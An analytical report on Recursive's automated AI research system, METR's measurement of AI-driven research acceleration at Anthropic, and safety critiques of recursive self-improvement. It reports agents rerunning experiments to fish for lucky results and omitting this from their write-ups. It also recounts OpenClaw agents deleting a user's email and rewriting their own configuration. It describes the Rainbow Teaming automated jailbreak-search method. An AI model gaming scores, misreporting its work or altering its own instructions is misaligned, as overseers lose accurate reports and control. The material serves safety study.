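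Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, proposes a broader use for simulation. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk that borrowed some of Rocktäschel's slides, Socher (2026) described a future "Eureka machine" for all of science. It would combine existing knowledge, measurements, simulations and a physical laboratory, with a swarm of agents working across all of them. Socher argued that people can verify anything they can simulate, and then solve it with AI. That holds only if the simulation is accurate in the respect that matters, since a video of a battery that merely looks convincing would be of little use to a chemist.

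### Recursive's research system

On 11 June 2026 Recursive published its first results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. The company's system generates an idea, writes the code for it, tests it and checks that any gain is real, then uses the results to choose its next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines promising ones. The company draws on open-ended algorithms here, since a line that isn't yet the best may still contribute something later.

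Recursive tested the system on three public benchmarks. The scores to beat were the best that others had achieved.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
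| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on the chip | 0.699 out of 1 | 0.754 out of 1 |

Bits per byte measures compression, which Rocktäschel's book links to intelligence. A model at 0.9372 bits per byte could in principle compress a megabyte of text to about 117 kilobytes, and one at 0.9109 could compress it to about 114. The speedrun time fell by just under 3%, and the kernel score closed 18% of the gap to the estimated hardware limit.

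These improvements are modest, but people had already worked hard on two of the benchmarks. The previous NanoChat record came from a collaboration of several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents. The speedrun record built on 83 record-setting contributions by people, according to a slide from Socher's talk published by AI Engineer (2026).

The system also went beyond adjusting settings. On NanoChat, it added lookup tables for short sequences of text and let the model learn how much to use them, which Socher considers truly novel. In another test, it improved an unoptimised model from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the collaboration's record. Recursive acknowledges that the system may not have rediscovered techniques independently, since the underlying language models may already have learned many of the published ones.

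It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the open-ended design. A month earlier, general-purpose coding agents had also beaten people at a version of the speedrun. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps. Claude Code reached 2,930, against a human baseline of 2,990. The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours and 10,000 runs. The rules differ too much to rank the systems, but persistence and computing power clearly help a lot on this kind of task. Recursive could learn more by switching off the open-ended parts of its system one at a time, as Fernando and colleagues did with Promptbreeder.

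A trick that helps a tiny model may also do little for a large one. Lookup tables spare a model that trains for five minutes from learning common sequences, but a model that trains for months can learn them anyway. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 speedrun attempts by 18 models, expresses no strong conviction that methods from such contests will scale. The kernels are probably more useful, since faster calculations save money on models of any size.

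People set all the objectives. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy created the NanoChat task, speedrunners maintain the speedrun task, and SOL-ExecBench comes from Nvidia. Recursive's staff picked these three partly because they give quick feedback and clear scores. In July, Recursive and Amazon announced a plan to jointly develop infrastructure for automated AI research at a much larger scale.

### A given score and an open question

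Socher called the NanoChat work an important milestone but "not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement). By his definition, an AI recursively improves itself when it recognises its own shortcomings, has access to everything from its initial training to the software around it, and updates the whole system in its next version. Recursive's system improved a small model that had no part in the research. If the company used the new kernels to train the next version of its research system, that system would have contributed in a small way to its own improvement.

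Promptbreeder is closer to the definition in one respect, because it goes on to use the mutation-prompts it improves. But it changes only text. Recursive's system can change how a model learns, though so far it has done so for a different model.

In the company's announcement with Amazon, Socher argued for having AI improve itself on the grounds that "AI is code, and AI can code." This is true of the training program, but a model also depends on data, months of computing and many decisions about what to try. Agents do best when someone has already made those decisions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that their agents outperformed human researchers on one unsolved problem, in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. But people had chosen that problem and specified it well.

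*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two harder case studies. The agents still did not have to find a research question, because each received the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test that falls between these cases. People supplied the score, but an agent had to invent a training method that would raise it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the agents' methods with one that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper about that method, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

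Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match the paper's result.

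So a clear score is not enough. With 3,000 GPU-hours, a system could run the five-minute NanoChat task 36,000 times, which leaves room for many bad ideas. Experiments on larger models take much longer, so an agent must be better at choosing which ones to run. It must also report the results honestly. Recursive's validation step, which checks for tricks and lucky runs, addresses the problem that Owen and Bye found, but the company chose benchmarks where such checks are relatively easy. Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they expect newer models to improve quickly.

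### What is happening inside a laboratory

The acceleration at Anthropic suggests the opposite. Staff at the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

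Other reasonable choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the acceleration. METR holds much more tentatively that most of the current acceleration comes from AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

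The findings of Epoch and METR are compatible. Epoch tested whether an agent could invent a method alone, while METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together. If AI did half the work on each project in no time and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast, even though AI could not complete a project alone. Research could speed up further only if AI took over some of the people's half.

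Recursive self-improvement requires AI research to keep getting faster. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and these views are her own.

Whether research speeds up explosively depends on how much progress each doubling of its speed requires. Suppose the first doubling takes a year's worth of progress at the original pace. If the next needs the same amount of progress, it takes six months, the one after takes three, and the whole series finishes within two years. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, because the easy improvements have gone, each takes a full year, and research still speeds up but without an explosion. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop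 further acceleration over the next year, but one estimated doubling is not enough to show which case applies.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress that the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

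This acceleration makes Rocktäschel's two-year target for self-improving AI more plausible, but it does not especially favour his method, because it came from a large laboratory where people still direct the work. The case for open-ended search would be stronger if Recursive's system outperformed ordinary coding agents using the same amount of computation on a problem where nobody had supplied a measure of success.

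## His position on risk and the replies of safety-focused critics

Rocktäschel discusses the dangers of open-ended AI most fully in the 2024 position paper. Recursive's public statements on safety are much shorter. Rocktäschel's co-founder Jeff Clune, giving his personal view, has offered the most detailed defence of the company's decision to go ahead. Most critics address Clune, Anthropic or open-ended AI in general, and few mention Rocktäschel.

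### The risks in the 2024 paper

Hughes and colleagues think open-endedness brings risks beyond those of foundation models. They group these risks by how knowledge arises and passes between people and AI, and suggest research on each.

| Source of risk | What could go wrong | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates things and acts | A discovery has harmful uses, or an agent pursues a goal nobody intended | Limits on risky exploration, penalties for large side effects |
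| People try to understand AI | Artifacts become too complex for informed oversight | Automated tools for interpreting models, systems that explain or teach |
| People try to guide AI | There may be no clear objective to adjust, and the system is unpredictable by design | Human feedback, alerts about unexpected and important artifacts |
| Society adapts | New capabilities harm institutions, or feedback loops cause sudden crashes like those in financial markets | Rules that governments can change quickly |
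| Everything interacts | Parts that are safe separately cause trouble together | Monitoring, rapid joint responses, safeguards that improve after each failure |

The paper calls solutions to these problems the minimum specification for an open-ended system worth building. Many of the problems are also practical. A system exploring all of mathematics might overwhelm its users with obscure theorems, and a method for steering it towards interesting results could also steer it away from dangerous ones. But the remedies are mostly directions for research, and the paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

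Part of the paper's answer to the oversight problem is that a system is no longer open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. However, the system can keep running after it stops meeting that definition. Artifacts that people can learn from can also be harmful, as the design of a weapon can be.

The last remedy in the table is the most contestable. Hughes and colleagues argue that because nobody can predict new knowledge, some safety failures may be unavoidable but solvable once they appear. They want safeguards that get stronger with each failure, roughly as aviation has improved through the investigation of crashes. This approach works only if the early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to study, and people who fear losing control of superhuman AI doubt that they will be.

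### What Recursive has promised

In his May 2026 launch post, Rocktäschel wrote about AI that experiments on how to "safely improve itself". Safety is therefore part of what the system is supposed to research, but the phrase doesn't specify what would count as a safe improvement.

Recursive promised on its home page that month to prioritise safety throughout, and to maximise the benefits of its system while reducing the risks. The page gave no capability thresholds, safety tests or conditions for stopping. Clune says the company will expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. Outsiders couldn't use these statements to check whether Recursive was keeping its promises.

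Some larger developers have committed to more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR studied use capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Recursive is not on the December 2025 list, but its founders were only just incorporating it then, so its absence is not evidence of its intentions.

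The most relevant threshold for Recursive would concern self-improvement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. That is a fair excuse for not having a precise threshold, but Recursive could still publish what it measures, who reviews the results and who has the authority to stop a run.

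### Clune's reasons for going ahead

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he takes the dangers extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them. He says he works on the technology anyway because its benefits outweigh its risks, humanity will inevitably build it, and open-ended methods can help make AI safer.

Clune describes larger potential benefits than Rocktäschel usually does. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and provide nearly free personal education, though he expects massive disruption along the way. These hopes are a reason to build superintelligence at some point, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the essay does not settle whether building it sooner would be better.

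Greenblatt's objection matters because the benefits don't disappear if they arrive later. Suppose superintelligence would bring 1,000 good years if it went well and nothing if it went badly. A one-year delay would lose about 0.1% of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The best reply is that this calculation adds up benefits over many generations, while someone dying of leukaemia this year would lose everything by waiting. How much delay is justified therefore depends on whose benefits count and how much safer a year of work would make the technology, neither of which Clune estimates.

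His second reason has a similar gap. If someone will certainly build self-improving AI, it is better for careful people to be among the builders, provided their joining doesn't make things worse. For example, the chance of disaster might be 20% if a careless company gets there first and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful company's entry speeds up the race and adds ten percentage points to both figures, the risk is 25% even if it wins, compared with 20% if it had stayed out. Recursive has hired researchers, raised a lot of money and published results that competitors can study, so it probably has some effect on the pace, though that effect may be small next to that of the largest laboratories.

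Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. He analyses the choice as a game in which each party decides whether to start while another party makes the same decision. If each would rather wait as long as the other waits, they mainly need a way to reassure each other, but if each would rather start whatever the other does, they need an enforceable agreement. "Inevitable" describes the second situation better than the first, and Clune doesn't say why he thinks we are in it.

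Anthropic, one of the companies furthest ahead, has treated a slowdown as at least possible. In its June 2026 essay "When AI Builds Itself", it wanted laboratories, including its own, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The proposal is addressed to frontier developers in general, not to Rocktäschel. It weakens the claim that nobody in the race would ever stop, though a company risks little by supporting a joint slowdown while it doubts that its rivals will agree. Scientific American also points out that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates monitoring and enforcement. However, large data centres are hard to hide, which may make monitoring easier.

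### Using AI to find AI's failures

Clune's third reason is the easiest to test because he cites published work. One of his examples is Rainbow Teaming, an automated red-teaming method in which one AI system searches for inputs that make another fail. Rocktäschel, but not Clune, was one of that paper's twelve authors.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, wanted test prompts that were varied as well as effective. A search that only rewards success tends to find one trick and repeat it. Their program instead keeps an archive in the form of a grid, with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of prompt along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The program repeats four steps:

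1. It picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to fill.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell.
3. The model under test responds to the new prompt.
4. Another language model compares this response with the one to the cell's current prompt, and the archive keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe response.

A prompt that works in one cell can thus become a stepping stone to a prompt for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether this helped by running a version that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, and that version found fewer successful prompts.

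After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses from a small version of Llama 2, a Meta model with safety training. The researchers then built 15 archives, retrained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The share of prompts that drew unsafe responses fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model kept nearly all of its general ability, as measured by two tests on which its scores fell by less than one percentage point.

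This strongly supports Clune's claim that open-ended search can find weaknesses and help to fix them. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The 300 held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, whereas the new search could adapt to the retrained one, so the 39% figure is a better guide to how well a determined attacker would do. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and retraining to reduce it, but did not test this.

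A system that changes itself makes the problem harder, because each archive describes only one version of a model. Every new version needs a new search, so a company that produces versions quickly has to search just as quickly. People also chose the ten kinds of harm in advance. The program can find new ways to cause a listed harm, but its archive has no cell for a harm nobody thought of. It also judges single responses to single prompts. An AI that does research could answer every prompt safely and still make a subtle change to its successor's training that causes trouble later.

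### Letting models argue

Rocktäschel and nine co-authors also studied how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do, a problem he raises in his book but doesn't solve. The 2024 paper is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues; this is John Hughes, not the Edward Hughes of the position paper). Clune doesn't cite it, but it bears on the same question of whether AI can help people oversee AI.

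The researchers used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two language models that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. A judge who could not read the story read their arguments and chose an answer. The models could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
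|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The single-adviser column is the harder comparison for debate. In that setup, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Compared with this setup, debate raised accuracy by ten percentage points for human judges and 22 for language-model judges.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and submit the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard only one adviser. A persuasive model that argues for a wrong answer can mislead a judge who hears nothing else, but in a debate its opponent can point out the errors. The truth was easier to defend than a wrong answer on these questions, which is encouraging because it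 suggests that debate could keep working as models get better at arguing.

However, the debaters differed from the judges only in having read the story, while a superhuman researcher might also reason in ways its judges can't follow. The study used models whose training inclined them to honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Their setup also depends on the verified quotations, because without them the model defending a wrong answer could invent a different story. Models debating whether a change to an AI system is safe would have no finished text to quote from, although experiments could supply some of the evidence.

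Errors also matter more in a loop. If a judge with 88% accuracy rules on ten changes, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 28%. This is not a forecast, because a later check may catch an earlier mistake. The judges' confidence was a fair guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. At that accuracy, ten independent rulings would all be right about 54% of the time, and someone would still have to deal with the other 35% of questions.

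### Creativity and control

Criticism of open-ended AI on safety grounds began among its own advocates. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone could control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. People use these systems to find things they would not have thought of, so they can't list in advance everything the systems should avoid. The three hoped to make open-ended search safe rather than stop it. Their paper concerns the whole field and appeared six years before Recursive's launch.

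The best reply is that people can limit what a system may do without predicting what it will find. A laboratory can let a program propose any experiment and still deny it internet access. This works less well if the program produces a more capable AI system, because there is no point in confining that system unless people eventually use it.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, come closer to addressing Rocktäschel directly. They cite his ICLR keynote as a sign of growing interest in the field and adopt the position paper's definition of open-endedness, but use it to criticise the programme. Under that definition, novelty requires artifacts that are ever harder to predict, so they conclude that unpredictability is built into open-ended AI and limits anyone's ability to foresee harm.

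The definition also requires learnability, which answers Sheth and colleagues' worry for some open-ended systems but not all. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts helps supervisors predict a given later one, but it doesn't guarantee that they learn fast enough to keep up. Suppose an observer who has seen *t* artifacts has an expected loss of *T* − *t* on artifact *T*. Someone who has seen everything so far always has a loss of 1 on the next artifact, so they keep up. If the loss is instead *T* − *t*/2, the system is still novel and learnable, but the same observer has a loss of 6 on artifact 11 and 51 on artifact 101, so even the most attentive supervisors fall further behind.

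Their account of safety testing needs a similar correction. They define an artifact's risk as its expected harm, given what the observer knows at time *t*. A safety certificate fails if one artifact's risk is below the acceptable limit but a later one's is above it. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so the observer could already foresee the problem and plan to stop. It is more dangerous if the later artifact also looks safe and the estimate is wrong. Their formula leaves that case out, although their discussion is clearly about it.

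Sheth and colleagues also describe two incidents with OpenClaw, a software agent. In one, the agent's memory filled up, and the process that condensed it dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting its user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Neither agent was open-ended in the formal sense. A block on deletion outside the agent's control would have prevented the first incident. The second is closer to what Recursive is trying to build. The change in the agent's behaviour went unnoticed for two weeks even though the instructions were in a text file that anyone could read, and changes to a model's weights are much harder to inspect.

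Another argument is that open-ended systems have no fixed objective, so their values emerge from the process and may drift. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction but produced people who crave sugar. This argument applies better to the systems Rocktäschel wants than to those he and Recursive have described so far, which optimize scores that people chose. Sheth and colleagues also think it would be hard to trace how an open-ended system arrived at a result, because small early changes can have large effects. But they underrate how traceable the method can be. A search that stores each artifact along with its ancestors can leave a clearer record than ordinary training, which makes an enormous number of small adjustments to a single model.

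The practical disagreement is about timing. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness research to go forward together. Sheth and colleagues call for safety before deployment in their title, but in the paper they say people must address the risks before further development. The difference between deployment and development matters for Recursive because a system that improves itself inside the company's own data centre might go through many versions before anyone deploys it, and a rule about deployment would not cover those versions.

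### Taking people out of the loop

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objects to the goal of fully autonomous self-improvement. He calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an Associated Press report that Fortune published as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). His main reason is that AI works much faster than people and that research accelerates as AI does more of it.

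Aguirre was talking about Anthropic, which had just announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision. But his objection also applies to Recursive's stated aim. Socher said in a May 2026 interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, that the entire research process, including validation, would be automatic. Validation is the step where a person would otherwise have the best chance of noticing a problem.

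Speeding up research also increases the share of time spent on human review. If a round of research takes a week and a review takes a day, the review takes an eighth of the total time. If AI shortens the round to an hour, the same review takes 96% of the total, and the company has a strong reason to review only occasionally or let AI do it. Automated checks like Recursive's may catch errors that tired people miss, but they are most useful for errors that someone has thought to look for.

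John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist also quoted in the report, is calmer about the risk. He says people have used AI models to help build the next ones for years, and that experiments in which AI improves AI have produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. Rocktäschel made a similar point in June when he said that self-improving AI had in a sense always existed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole practice is new and should stop, but it doesn't address Aguirre's objection to removing people from the process, and years of experience with supervised systems are limited evidence about unsupervised ones.

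Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. At present it includes engineers, budgets and data centres as well as a model, and people can still intervene in each of these. Recursive could automate the research and still keep some of them under human control, for instance by requiring a person to approve each new version before it takes over from the last. This rule would slow the loop down, but outsiders could check whether Recursive was following it.
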